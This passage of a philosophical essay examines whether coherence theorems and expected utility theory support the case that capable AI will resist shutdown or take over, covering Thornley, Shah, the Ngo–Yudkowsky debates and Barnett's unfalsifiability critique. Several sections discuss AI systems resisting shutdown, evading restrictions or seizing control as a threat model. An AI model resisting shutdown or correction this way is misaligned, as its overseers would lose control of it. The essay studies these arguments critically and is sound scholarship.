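Elliott Thornley, another philosopher, attacked the argument at completeness in a 2023 post titled *There are no coherence theorems*. His claim was that people cite various theorems as proof that an agent must maximise expected utility or else risk a sure loss, and that none of those theorems proves it. Suppose a woman has no preference between a job in Oslo and a job in Lisbon, and still has none after the Oslo employer takes £100 off the salary. She isn't indifferent, because then the £100 would have settled it. She has a gap in her preferences.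 It looks as though we can exploit her by getting her to swap Oslo for Lisbon, then Lisbon for Oslo at the lower salary. But she can protect herself with one rule, which is never to accept anything worse than an option she has already given up. She then loses nothing for certain, and no set of utilities represents her preferences, since Lisbon would have to be equal to both versions of Oslo. (Thornley's proposals for AI agents that accept shutdown make use of gaps like this.)

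Bales suspects that the argument for completeness works for his purposes, because he wants to model how AI systems behave, whereas Thornley asks whether they will really decide by maximising expected utility. Bales's view has some merit, because if the woman ends up in Lisbon and refuses the reduced offer from Oslo, an observer could easily conclude that she had preferred Lisbon to that offer all along.

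Bales's case against the second premise rests partly on organisations that do well despite cyclic preferences. On a three-person company board, Alice and Bob may prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The board's majority preferences then form a cycle, yet companies with boards like this survive in competitive markets. A money pump does no harm unless somebody knows about the cyclic preferences, wants to exploit them and can. Fraudsters mostly don't use this method, since they can lie to people whose preferences are consistent. Consistent preferences also take a lot of computation and effort to achieve. Working out the best action in enough detail is computationally intractable, and the effort developers spend on making a system's preferences consistent could go into teaching it about the stock market. Bales accepts a weaker claim, that there will be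 some pressure on AI systems to behave roughly like maximisers, mostly in situations they meet often or where exploitation is a serious risk.

The first two premises could probably be patched. The third fails because of Shah's construction, and Bales shows that the same construction lets us describe even the victim of the money pump as not exploited. If the agent wanted a banana at the first trade, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third, each trade got it something it valued more than the penny it paid. Grace's essay for the research group AI Impacts gives a comic version, in which an airline boasts of having money-pumped a passenger who isn't worried. Someone who flies from London to Rome, on to Athens and back to London has paid three fares to end up where she started, but she wanted the holiday.

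Shah also shows how little the theorem contributes by imagining a world without chance, where the AI could predict everything perfectly. Most people who fear advanced AI would fear it just as much there. But the theorem's results about gambles would hardly apply, leaving only transitivity, which means that a system that chooses A over B and B over C will also choose A over C. Shah asks whether anyone really thinks the danger of AI follows from that.

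Shah thinks people are likely to build goal-directed AI, but he argues that the theorems don't support this expectation, because they describe how an agent with goals should handle them and don't imply that a system will have goals of any particular kind. In a reply, *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, Ronny Fernandez accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence arguments and goal-directedness. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace also argues that there is a connection.

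Yudkowsky answered Shah in 2026 and thought Shah had lost track of the original argument. He said that if developers train a system in almost any environment that grades later outcomes, strategies that run in circles will score poorly. A system could in principle have an overwhelming preference for histories that contain circular trades, but training would "crush out" such a preference. For the same reason, animals mostly behave as if they had ranked desires.

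This argument is different from the theorem alone, and much better. Another commenter pointed out to Yudkowsky that the case for danger has to show two things, first that future outcomes are what matter to the system, and then that a very competent system of that kind will do alarming things. The commenter said that training on outcomes is a valid way to support the first part, and that companies already train their systems this way. But Yudkowsky's earlier writing had tended to assume the first part without argument.

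The same commenter imagined a pretend stock market for a class of teenagers who don't care about making money and only want the prices to show funny numbers such as 666. There would be easy profits everywhere, but nobody would take them. Someone objected that these students would soon run out of pretend money, leaving the market to players with more coherent methods. That is true if any of the students are playing to make money. To predict how the market will behave, we have to know what the students want and what happens to those who lose, and neither follows from the theorem.

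So the money pump constrains AI systems once we know that they value money, or something else that a trader could take from them. Bales says that we need to limit which utility functions we attribute to a system, perhaps by studying how current systems turn out or by assuming that simpler functions are more likely. He admits that the argument then loses much of its appeal, because it had seemed to require hardly any knowledge of the systems. He also wonders whether we would learn more from that knowledge than from the formal model.

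### The same trick in ethics and economics

Moral philosophers call their version of this "consequentializing", which means rewriting a moral theory as a ranking of outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives the example of someone who believes that acts are right because God wills them, and that God wills us to keep the Ten Commandments. A consequentialist can copy this theory by saying that acts are right when no available alternative has a better outcome, and that any outcome in which you break a commandment is worse than one in which you don't. The two theories forbid the same acts and differ only in their reasons for forbidding them.

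If any theory can be rewritten as consequentialist, the rewriting is no evidence for consequentialism. Philosophers have pointed out that one can "Kantianize" theories just as easily. Kantians think, roughly, that right acts show proper respect for humanity. If we add that an act shows proper respect exactly when it produces the most pleasure, utilitarianism becomes a Kantian theory. The philosopher James Dreier concludes that theories which agree about every act in every possible world are the same theory in different notation, just as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. On his view, the distinction between consequentialist and other theories is empty.

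The philosopher Campbell Brown argues that the method has limits. If a theory holds that A is morally better than B, B better than C and C better than A (the same cycle as in the fruit example), no transitive ranking of outcomes will match it. Some philosophers reply that the consequentialist can use a cyclic ranking. That would remove one of the few remaining restrictions on what counts as a ranking.

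In an older objection, E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross held that if we think a broken promise makes an outcome bad, we think so only because breaking promises is wrong. The badness of the outcome then can't explain why the act is wrong, since we had to know the act was wrong before we could judge the outcome bad.

Philosophers who hope that consequentializing will explain something start from judgments about what a person ought to prefer, rather than reading the ranking off the verdicts about what people ought to do. These two kinds of judgment may differ. For example, if a rescuer can save only one of two groups, a mother perhaps ought to prefer that he save the smaller group because her child is in it, even if he ought to save the larger one. These philosophers then adjust both sets of judgments until they fit together, and accept that the result may not match the original theory everywhere.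 Because the ranking could have disagreed with the verdicts, their agreement is informative.

Others use the automatic method without claiming that it explains anything. Seth Lazar rewrites his own non-consequentialist theory as a ranking so he can apply decision theory to cases where the facts are uncertain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers with aims like his readily concede that the rewritten theories are gimmicky. The debate is still open, but neither side thinks that a ranking copied from the verdicts explains them.

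Economists have had a similar dispute since 1938, when Paul Samuelson proposed inferring people's preferences from what they buy, an approach now called revealed preference. Critics suspected that it was circular, since it seems to explain a purchase by a preference when the only evidence for that preference is the purchase.

The claim needn't be true by definition or untestable. Suppose a loaf costs £1 and a cheese costs £2, and a shopper spends £5 on one loaf and two cheeses when she could have bought two loaves and one cheese for £4. The next week the prices are swapped, and she spends £5 on two loaves and one cheese when she could have bought her first basket for £4. If she always prefers more bread and cheese to less, no stable ranking of baskets fits both choices. Each week she could have bought the other basket plus a little extra, so the ranking would have to put each basket above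 the other.

The test works because we assumed in advance that she was choosing between quantities of bread and cheese and wanted more of both. Without the second assumption, we could say that she is indifferent between all baskets, which would fit any purchase. We could also say that she enjoys buying whatever is expensive, which fits both weeks.

The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1993 that redescribing a choice is sometimes correct. A polite guest leaves the last apple in the bowl, but would take one if there were two. Choosing nothing over an apple in one case and an apple over nothing in the other looks inconsistent, but taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two. Sen concluded that we can't tell whether choices are consistent from the choices alone, and that we also have to know something about what the person is trying to do.

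Most of us know the rule about the last apple, and we can use it to predict that the guest will leave the last biscuit as well. We could also ask her about it. We have no such support for "an apple when the alternative is a banana", which the friend made up after seeing the choices, and we can't use it to predict anything about biscuits.

### Honour as an exception

Ngo and Yudkowsky argued over a possible exception to consequentialism in the second of their published 2021 conversations. Ngo had asked what a person's utility function is defined over. Yudkowsky said that the best way to grasp his concept of utility might be to take an agent whose choices supposedly can't obey expected utility, then find a way to pump money out of it or to offer it money that it would pass up. He recommended doing this a few dozen times.

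Ngo asked Yudkowsky to suppose that an agent has a concept such as honour, which leads it to turn down offers of money. Yudkowsky replied that either we can see honour as helping to navigate "a path through time to a destination", or optimisation for other ends would not have produced it. Ngo objected that people often don't see their own concepts, such as the instinct not to kill, as routes to a destination, yet evolution produced those concepts anyway. Yudkowsky answered that people's failure to see this was a "defect of human reflectivity about their consequentialist structure", not a departure from the structure itself.

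Part of the disagreement was a misunderstanding, which Ngo and Yudkowsky sorted out a few minutes later. Yudkowsky meant that an onlooker could see where the person's honour led, but Ngo had thought he meant that the person could see it. Yudkowsky complained that people think consequentialism happens only when somebody consciously reasons about consequences in words.

Given this, the remark about reflectivity is less evasive than it sounds. A heart pumps blood whether or not its owner has studied anatomy, and honour could likewise serve a purpose that an honourable person has never thought about. But a physiologist can tell us what the heart is for and what will happen if it stops, whereas Yudkowsky didn't say what goal honour serves or whose goal it is. If the goal is evolution's, then honour is a habit that helped our ancestors leave descendants, and the person who has it needn't be predicting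 anything. Under Arbital's definitions, that would count as pseudoconsequentialism. If the goal is the person's own, we need to know what it is before we can tell whether honour helps her achieve it.

Suppose a solicitor refuses £500 to reveal a client's secret. The table lists some outcomes an onlooker might say she is pursuing, and what would show each suggestion to be wrong.

| Proposed destination | What would count against it |
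|---|---|
| As much money as possible | She refuses even when she expects no later gain from refusing |
| A good reputation | She refuses even when nobody could ever find out |
| As few betrayals as possible by her, over her whole life | She won't betray one client today to prevent herself from betraying five next week |
| A life in which she does exactly what she in fact does | Nothing |

The third row uses a distinction from ethics. Many people think it is sometimes wrong to break a moral rule even when breaking it now would mean you break it less often overall. A solicitor who values honour as an outcome, and so wants to commit as few betrayals as possible, would betray the one client, but one who treats honour as a rule about what to do now would refuse. If a solicitor refused in all three cases, her behaviour would contradict the claim that she is steering towards any of the first three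 destinations. The fourth destination is Shah's utility function again.

Yudkowsky's exercise has the same gap. Ngo's agent satisfies the exercise by passing up money. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the agent wanted money, and we can't tell that from its turning the money down.

His second possibility is more promising. If optimisation for other ends wouldn't produce honour, then an honourable agent could be a real exception that we shouldn't expect training or evolution to give us. That is a claim about the world, and a counterexample would be a trait that survives selection even though it hinders the outcome being selected for. Yudkowsky began to argue the point from evidence, doubting that an instinct not to kill is universal among humans and citing from memory a high rate of killing among Yanomami men. But an argument of this kind has to specify the outcome first. It also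 has to allow for traits that once helped achieve that outcome and no longer do, without using that allowance to explain away every trait that doesn't help.

The solicitor matters to developers because they might want an AI system with a similar trait. Such a system would never block its own shutdown, even to save the project or to stop another copy from resisting shutdown tomorrow. Somebody could write a utility function for it that gives a score of 0 to every history in which it blocks a shutdown. By that definition the system is a consequentialist, yet it still lets people switch it off. To predict that a capable AI will resist shutdown, Yudkowsky needs the narrower claim that training on hard tasks would remove the trait or never produce it. That may well be true, but no theorem about utility functions can show it.

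## What has the theory predicted?

Theorems about utility can't show how training will shape an AI system, but correct predictions would be another reason to trust the theory. On 14 September 2021, in the second published transcript of their conversations, Ngo asked Yudkowsky for successful predictions made with expected utility theory. They argued about it for most of an hour. Yudkowsky stated one prediction about future AI and several about people, which Ngo thought too obvious to count for much.

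The question grew out of a complaint by Yudkowsky. He and Ngo had got stuck earlier that day on what counts as consequentialism, and he wrote that his critics seemed to have no experience of a simple generalisation that keeps working in new and unobvious cases. He thought that when he described some behaviour as "navigating a path through time", they heard him as they would hear someone who blames capitalism for everything wrong with the world, and who can fit any event into that story but can't use it to predict anything. Ngo replied that it matters how much predictive power the supposed pattern provides.

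### From the savanna to the Moon

Ngo suggested economics as a field that might have provided evidence for expected utility. Yudkowsky preferred the Apollo programme, which he called much deeper evidence. He wrote that evolution trained "protein blobs" to run around the savanna, and that they also went to the Moon.

Apollo is good evidence that selection on one set of problems can produce minds that solve very different ones. It is weaker evidence about how such minds respond to correction. In 1970 NASA cancelled the last three planned landings, largely to save money, and the people who had put men on the Moon did not use force to stop it. But a programme that employed hundreds of thousands of people isn't a single agent, and Yudkowsky cited it only in support of utility.

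When Ngo said he was asking about predictions, Yudkowsky answered that there are few to point to, because people have usually already made a shallower version of each deep prediction. He imagined an evolutionary psychologist who explains human minds by what helped our ancestors reproduce, and who predicts that humans will enjoy activities associated with reproduction. A doubter, Simplicio, objects that he doesn't enjoy dressing up for dates. When she explains that she meant orgasms, he says that this is common sense, so it can't be an advance prediction. Yudkowsky thinks Simplicio has missed the most obvious evidence there is, because no other theory of the mind specifically predicts this fact, and organisms might just as easily have wanted things associated with rolling down hills.

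He said that expected utility theory also predicts that people's desires differ in strength, that they judge some events likelier than others, and that they favour actions with a good chance of bringing about what they most want. Humans wouldn't think like that if optimising hard for outcomes didn't produce minds that choose actions by their predicted results.

One of his examples is closer to the matter in dispute. If somebody wants money and a regulation stops him making it, the theory predicts that he will look for a way round the regulation. Step 3 of the competence argument is the same prediction with a shutdown in place of the regulation. For people, the prediction is often right and often wrong. A taxi driver who learns that he may work only ten hours a day might carry on with the meter off, or he might go home for supper. Expected utility theory fits either choice, depending on how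 much he values money, supper and keeping the law. Until we know that, we can't use the theory to predict what he will do.

### Does old evidence count?

Ngo accepted that most of a powerful theory's predictions won't be new. But he said that people have also derived novel predictions from the theory of evolution, and that deep theories tend to explain things in unexpected areas. He worried that when a theory fits the known facts very well, people easily overestimate how much those facts support it. The only reliable protection he knew of was to make predictions that could fail. People have also misapplied evolutionary psychology, and it is hard to tell who has without asking them for predictions in advance.

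Yudkowsky replied that he would love to have a theory with detailed predictions that no other theory made and that experiments had confirmed, but suggested that this was too much to expect. He said we have only two major cases of general optimisers to learn from, natural selection and humans, and that people who decline out of modesty to reason from them end up relying on other, unstated theories. But Ngo thought that if there are only two cases, it was a major omission that nobody had used a theory of intelligent agency to predict anything about either of them.

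Evidence that was known before a theory was proposed can still strongly support it. Astronomers had known for more than half a century that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed when Einstein calculated the right figure in 1915. This impressed people because his theory had nothing he could adjust to fit the known figure. A utility function, however, can be adjusted in many ways to fit observed behavior. The comparison with evolutionary psychology fails here, because evolutionary psychology predicts something about what organisms will want. Expected utility theory would fit even a species that spent its days rolling down hills, provided the animals did so efficiently.

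Yudkowsky lists only two powerful optimisers, and one of them, natural selection, is merely pseudoconsequentialist on Arbital's definitions. It was extremely slow, and Yudkowsky could reasonably say that AI companies want results sooner. But it solved hard engineering problems, such as building eyes and wings, without predicting anything.

### A hundred dice

Yudkowsky then asked whether numbers, addition and probability count as deep theories. Ngo said they do, and that all three had led to very successful novel predictions. When Yudkowsky asked for one from probability, Ngo cited most applications of the central limit theorem. Roughly stated, the theorem is that the sum of many independent chance quantities follows a bell-shaped curve, even if the separate quantities don't. For example, if we repeatedly throw a hundred fair dice, the totals will average 350, and about 95 per cent of them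 will lie between 317 and 383.

By that standard, Yudkowsky replied, he could claim every algorithm that uses expected utility, such as the rules for when to stop searching and accept an offer. He thought this would be too easy and invalid, and that it had little to do with whether anything like them appears inside an advanced AI. In the comments under the transcript, a reader suggested counting the successes of reinforcement learning. Its basic equation sets the value of a situation equal to the immediate reward plus the expected value of what follows, assuming the best choice of action. Ngo found the example helpful but said he would need to think much more about it. Yudkowsky's objection seems to apply here too, because programmers wrote that equation into those systems. Their success shows that expected value is useful for designing such systems, but not whether a network trained in some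 other way will arrive at it unaided.

Ngo was right that we can predict the dice, but besides the theorem, we need to assume that the dice are fair and don't affect one another. If the total came to 420 every time, we would check the dice rather than revise the theorem.

Yudkowsky made a similar distinction in the comments. He thought Ngo was treating probability theory as the same kind of theory as Newton's theory of gravity, which people had used to predict Neptune's existence. He wrote that the proper question about an abstraction such as utility is how we know that some real thing ends up close to it. Ngo answered that he first had to know whether the abstraction makes sense outside the limited, artificial cases where it is well defined. He compared being asked where utility theory goes wrong about AI to being asked where fluid dynamics goes wrong about the economy. He admitted that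 he was exaggerating, but he wanted advance predictions because someone with only an evocative metaphor would struggle to produce impressive ones.

Yudkowsky is right that it makes no sense to test the mathematics of expected utility by experiment. But he also asks how close a real system comes to that abstraction, and we can answer that only by observing whether real systems behave as the abstraction predicts, which is more or less what Ngo had asked for.

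### Less certain than thermodynamics

Yudkowsky said that when a theory lacks such predictions, he adjusts his confidence and proceeds anyway. If the subject were thermodynamics, he wrote, "we wouldn't even be having this debate". He would just say that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine. Without a theory of that kind, he says only that a conclusion looks likely and that we can also watch for a miracle. He compared himself to someone lost in a forest who works out which way is probably north but would be wrong to walk as confidently as if he had a detailed map.

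This is a real concession, and it is in tension with what he had said six days earlier, when he and Ngo discussed why people keep proposing AI designs that supposedly avoid consequentialism. Yudkowsky likened these people to inventors of perpetual motion machines, who respond to each refutation by designing a more complicated machine. Such inventors are certainly wrong, but on his later account, someone who hopes for a capable AI that isn't a consequentialist is betting against what Yudkowsky considers a good guess. He did, however, correct Ngo's summary of the earlier conversation to make clear that he was describing what happens by default.

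He also gave the example of political superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events. He correctly pointed out that they often do this without a clearly stated theory, but we know they are good because somebody recorded and scored their forecasts.

Soares, who was moderating, suspected a deeper disagreement about what can be concluded from which observations. They did not pursue this and went on to discuss governments.

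### The prediction about trained networks

Yudkowsky did state an advance prediction during this exchange. If developers train an AI that is otherwise "a large blob of layers" until it starts solving lots of novel problems, he expects it will tend to assign weights to aspects of outcomes and to possible courses of events, then multiply the two to divide limited resources between conflicting plans. He qualified this with "by default, usually, roughly". Ngo repeated that he was asking for successful predictions, and the conversation moved on.

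The prediction deserved more attention, because multiplying chances by values is quite a specific rule. Suppose a trained system runs a laboratory with enough computer time for only one project, a vaccine or a diagnostic test. We vary the chances of success and watch what it chooses. It is indifferent between a 20 per cent chance of the vaccine and a 60 per cent chance of the test. If it multiplies, it must value the vaccine three times as highly as the test, and we can now predict its other choices. The last column of the table shows a rival rule, under which the system picks the vaccine whenever its chance of success is less than 40 percentage points below the test's.

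| Chance of vaccine | Chance of test | If it multiplies | If it goes by the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | Indifferent | Indifferent |
| 10% | 40% | Test (3 × 10 is less than 40) | Vaccine |
| 30% | 80% | Vaccine (3 × 30 is more than 80) | Test |

A system that solved many novel problems would count against Yudkowsky's claim if it chose as in the last column, or if its choices fitted no weights at all because they changed with the wording of the question or the order of the options. Whoever runs the test has to list the outcomes beforehand, or else any pattern of choices will fit, as it did for the twitching robot. They also have to decide how many misses "usually, roughly" allows and how many novel problems are "lots". Researchers have since begun to measure how consistent language models' choices are.

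Like the system that built the footbridge, a system that passes this test might still take its aims from whoever is in charge, or put more weight on stopping when told to than on finishing any vaccine. A system that would resist being stopped before it finished its vaccine could also pass.

### Bacteria as accountants

John Wentworth, a commenter who also works on AI safety, made the most detailed prediction in the discussion. He presented it as an advance prediction because he had seen no experimental results testing it.

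A bacterium needs amino acids, membrane lipids and other resources, as well as energy, which it carries in a molecule called ATP. It can often turn a resource A into B and B back into A, which is useful because its surroundings may contain plenty of either. If the round trip burns energy, we would expect the bacterium not to run both reactions at once. Wentworth generalised this to the whole network of reactions. He predicted that, at any given time, we can assign a value to every resource so that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products.

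Suppose that turning A into B uses up one unit of energy, E, and that turning B back into A uses none. If the cell runs both reactions, the values must satisfy

*v*(B) ≥ *v*(A) + *v*(E)  and  *v*(A) ≥ *v*(B)

Together these imply that *v*(E) ≤ 0, so energy would have to be worthless to the cell. Since it isn't, the cell shouldn't run both. In a real network the waste might be spread over a loop of thirty reactions, where nobody would notice it by eye, but one list of values still has to work for every reaction. A list of positive values exists exactly when no mixture of the active reactions leaves the cell with less of something and no more of anything else.

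That much requires only utility. For expected utility, Wentworth considered reserves such as fat, which an organism stores for a future it can't foresee. The value of a reserve should be a weighted sum of its values in each possible future, with the same weights for every reserve. If the amount of fat an animal stores implies that it gives a hard winter a weight of one half, its other reserves should imply the same weight.

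Wentworth expected exceptions, especially in the networks that cells use for signalling, where cells sometimes burn energy to hold a concentration steady or to respond quickly. If biologists found an exception in metabolism, he expected them to discover that the cell was doing something useful that they hadn't yet understood. Another commenter complained that the theory would then survive its own failed predictions. Wentworth replied that this second prediction could also fail. If biologists investigated the exception and found nothing new, he would count that as a very big strike against expected utility theory.

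His reply is reasonable, and astronomers found Neptune in much the same way. Uranus seemed not to follow Newton's laws, so they supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, calculated where it should be, and looked there. But Wentworth doesn't specify what the useful activity would be, or how long biologists should search for one before giving up. Biochemists have been more specific in proposing that bumblebees run a wasteful loop of this kind in their flight muscles to keep warm. That is a much better explanation than "it must be good for something", because somebody can measure whether the loop produces enough heat.

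Ngo called the prediction very useful, and thought that collecting more like it was one of the most promising ways to help people understand what Yudkowsky meant. Nobody in the discussion reported a measurement. A successful test would support the idea that strong selection removes waste, which is relevant to Yudkowsky's expectation that training will remove it too. But a bacterium doesn't forecast anything, so the result would not show that efficient systems work by forecasting. Wentworth thinks a system can have consistent values without being consequentialist, and that a consequentialist with enough resources can be quite inconsistent.

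### What would have surprised Yudkowsky?

In their first conversation, Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's model of intelligence rules out AI that makes dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky answered that it rules out "very very little". He said that somebody with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could write a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5. His claims were about what people are likely to build first.

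He then conceded that it is plausibly much easier to build a superhuman theorem prover that isn't agentic, meaning one without goals of its own in the world. Human mathematicians pursue goals, he said, since they prove minor theorems on the way to major ones. But he could imagine a system that recognises patterns roughly as the language model GPT-3 does, inside an outer program that directs the search, as in the game-playing system AlphaZero. The outer program might be powerful enough without being able to reflect on itself. He said this view might turn out to be wrong, but his model doesn't require it to be.

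Yudkowsky returned to the subject eleven days after the argument about predictions, while exchanging written comments with Ngo on one of Ngo's essays. He was "pretty fine" with the idea of an AI proving the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, before the world ends, but less so with the idea of one designing nanomachinery. The table lists these remarks, others from the same month, and a follow-up he added in November.

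| Possible observation | Yudkowsky's view in 2021 |
|---|---|
| A superhuman theorem prover that isn't agentic | Plausible |
| A shallow system that proves one very hard theorem from memorised patterns | Not certain to work, but not ruled out |
| Problems he thought required a search for high-scoring results turn out not to | Would contradict his model |
| Five years of AI that could greatly raise world output, and is used for that | A very pleasant surprise, though no single principle forbids it |
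| An AI builds a system that makes two strawberries identical down to the cell, and the world survives | He doesn't think it can be done |

Even a brilliant theorem prover therefore wouldn't count against him, because he had said that such a prover need not be agentic. The third row is the closest to a test of the theory itself, but he gave no way to determine whether a problem was "about" search. The strawberry forecast is much more definite, but if he is right, nobody will survive the experiment to record the result.

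In the same conversation, he made the bolder forecast that AI would kill everyone before self-driving cars were commercialised. By November he thought he had worded this incautiously, and called it something he would "very tentatively guess". Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. But the forecast depended on how fast AI would improve and how slowly regulators would move, so its failure is hardly evidence about consequentialism.

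### Red cars and blue cars

To get from any of these predictions to resistance, we have to add claims about training. Yudkowsky had made some earlier that September. He said that developers who train a system to drive red cars will find that it can also drive blue ones, whether they like it or not, because the two skills have so much in common. A hard problem contains many smaller problems, and he expects training to find a few general patterns that solve them all before it finds a separate solution to each. So he thought a system that learns to do sufficiently superhuman engineering is likely to have abilities that extend to taking over the world. He thought this would plausibly happen more slowly if the system learned to prove theorems instead.

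In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson, who thought that AI would need separate training in many specialised domains. GPT-3 later generalised across tasks with a simpler design than even Yudkowsky had argued for, and he fairly counts this in his favour. Protein folding was less favourable to him. He had said in 2008 that a superintelligence would be able to solve it, but AlphaFold 2 largely did so with very little general intelligence, and he volunteered that he couldn't have predicted this. Ngo argued that chess, Go and protein folding had all been solved by systems far less general than people expected, and he thought that the same would happen with much scientific research. He admitted that his view deserved less credit because he had formed it after the event. Before GPT-3 and its predecessors appeared, his view had been closer to Yudkowsky's.

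Ngo also pointed to an earlier case in which Yudkowsky had relied heavily on one abstraction. In 2008, Yudkowsky argued that AI could advance very rapidly by improving itself. AI later advanced rapidly because companies used far more computing power, with hardly any self-improvement. Yudkowsky said his argument had been correct but about the wrong subject, because something else happened first. Ngo answered that the argument had also assumed, without saying so, that nothing else would come along to make self-improvement much less relevant, and that this assumption was false. "Sure," Yudkowsky wrote, adding that people should learn to say such assumptions out loud. Ngo thought the argument from consequentialism to extinction needs a similar assumption. Yudkowsky replied that his warnings to watch for an unexpected miracle already covered this, and asked why anyone should expect the surprise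 to come at that point in particular.

The comparison with cars has another gap, because a system that can drive blue cars may never do so. Yudkowsky said this himself, but he worried about how close the ability would be if the system's thinking ever happened to turn towards a blue car. How likely that is depends on what training does to the system's aims. We can't work it out from expected utility theory alone, which describes a driver who sticks to red cars just as well as one who doesn't.

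## Is the claim unfalsifiable, and compared with what?

Ngo asked for predictions so that he could decide how far to trust the theory. Matthew Barnett, another AI researcher, was harsher in a 2024 reply to MIRI's announcement of a communications strategy. He wrote that MIRI's researchers rarely offer novel predictions about what will happen before the catastrophe they expect, which makes their theories of doom "appear unfalsifiable".

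Barnett's complaint was mainly about confidence. Several people at MIRI seemed to put the chance of human extinction from AI this century above 80 per cent unless the world paused development, while he put it below 20. He thought that anyone whose model of the world supports the higher figure should be able to use it to make a checkable prediction about the years before any such extinction.

Yudkowsky usually answers that endpoints are easier to predict than the path to them. He and Soares make the same argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes losing control of superhuman AI as the "one easy call" in a field where the next few years are hard to imagine.

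Barnett called this answer a cop-out, but others in the discussion defended it with examples. Chemists can often predict how a reaction will end, although the unstable stages on the way are hard even to observe. People can predict that the chess program Stockfish will beat them, even though they can't predict its moves. Barnett replied that chemists have strong evidence that reactions settle, and that he had seen no comparable argument about AI. On the chess example, he asked why people and AI would be playing a zero-sum game at all, and why all the humans would be on the same side.

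The most useful example came from someone who agreed with him. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth may not know its colour, but she can predict where in the sky it will be next month. It seems right to expect a theory to predict what its own mechanism implies, but not everything that happens on the way to its endpoint. The competence argument should therefore predict how AI systems respond to being stopped as they become more capable.

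### What the 2025 essay attacks

In November 2025 Barnett returned to the complaint with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, which takes Yudkowsky and Soares's book as the nearest thing to a standard statement of the case. The three founded Mechanize, a company whose stated long-term goal is to enable the automation of all valuable work, so they have an obvious interest in the outcome.

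They take the book's central thesis to be that AI systems trained by roughly current methods will have alien preferences, very different from ours, and will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. This is mostly a claim about which aims training produces. Soares had kept that claim separate from the link between long tasks and wanting, and the book does too. Its third chapter, "Learning to Want", covers the link, and its fourth covers what AIs will want, as *Resources for Chapter 4* on the book's website makes clear.

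Barnett and colleagues mention the link only briefly. They write that people give AI systems new tools and abilities every day but rarely if ever catch them plotting to kill everyone, even though the theory would "most naturally predict" this.

They first say that the theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems and none about earlier ones. Later in the essay they drop this condition and say that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to foresee language models, failed to foresee that such capable systems would be easy to make friendly, and have claimed after each surprise that their theory allowed for it all along.

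Much of the essay attacks Soares's analogy with evolution, which the book illustrates with our unpredictable taste for ice cream. Barnett and colleagues argue that natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, adjusts every number in the network directly. They think this kind of training is more like a child learning from its culture. If everyone around a child considers lending money at interest immoral, the child will very probably grow up thinking so too.

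The best answer to this appeared in a comment on a repost of Barnett and colleagues' essay. The commenter wrote that developers can change any number in the network but don't know which ones to change, and that they rely on a simple measure of error and a standard rule for reducing it, both of which would easily fit into DNA. This answers the claim of fine control well, though developers also choose what a network learns from, which natural selection never did. Yudkowsky commented on the same repost, but about his finances. Neither he nor Soares seems to have published a reply to the essay's argument.

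### "Trained to want"

The book's case for the link starts from Stockfish, which it describes as "wanting" to win, much as Soares had described chess programs in 2023. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book, explains how the argument extends to training. Any successful chess engine will protect its queen because doing so helps to win games, so training that rewards winning will also produce the protective behaviour. In the book's words, a mind that "is being trained to succeed" is also "being trained to want".

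Because "want" is defined by behaviour, this is close to the near-tautology that Christiano criticised, but it also includes a forecast. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, another page on the book's website, argues that companies will make AI systems more skilled and that this will make them more "driven". It says the drive "comes automatically" and gives the example of OpenAI's model o1, which was unexpectedly persistent in a test of computer hacking, although its developers had trained it to solve puzzles in general rather than to hack.

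That could be false. Someone could train a model to be excellent at puzzles and find that it gives up as soon as a hacking exercise goes wrong. A few models like that would be evidence against this part of the link, so it is testable now. But o1's persistence doesn't show that a model would resist people, because o1 was persisting at what people had asked it to do.

### Is untestability mutual?

Kokotajlo discussed the 2024 complaint with Barnett in person and then published his own position, that falsifiability is a relation between two theories. On his account, calling a theory unfalsifiable is shorthand for saying that it makes the same predictions as some rival, which is then equally unfalsifiable. People who expect catastrophe and people who expect AI to turn out well may predict the same observations until it is too late to matter. He wrote that this would be unfortunate for us but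 wouldn't make the catastrophe less likely.

He also felt that critics had changed their objection. As he tells it, MIRI said that human-level AI was coming and would kill everyone, and almost everyone else denied both. Once evidence for the first part had accumulated, the critics accepted it and called the second part unfalsifiable. His history is a caricature, but it contains a fair point. A theory can be testable against one rival view but not against another. Observations that refute the view that human-level AI is impossible may not count against the view that it is coming and will be harmless.

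Another commenter objected that this isn't what most people mean by the word, and offered three theories. Each starts from premises the commenter wrote as "blah blah".

- Theory X concludes that the sky is green.
- Theory Y concludes that the sky is not green.
- Theory Z concludes that the sky could be green or not green.

X, Y and Z make different predictions, so by Kokotajlo's definition none is unfalsifiable relative to the others. But we can refute X or Y by looking up, while nothing we see could refute Z, so Z is untestable in another sense that doesn't depend on which rival we compare it with.

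Kokotajlo answered that we must be implicitly comparing Z with some rival. If the rival denies Z's premises and also allows any colour of sky, then looking at the sky won't help us choose. If the rival says that the sky is blue, then a blue sky counts against Z.

Whether Kokotajlo's method works depends on what "could be" means. Suppose Z gives green a probability of one half. If the sky is green, X did twice as well as Z, and if it isn't, Y did. Z is never refuted outright, but it always becomes less credible relative to whichever bolder theory was right. If the defender of Z won't give a probability, the three theories can't be compared this way, so the method doesn't apply.

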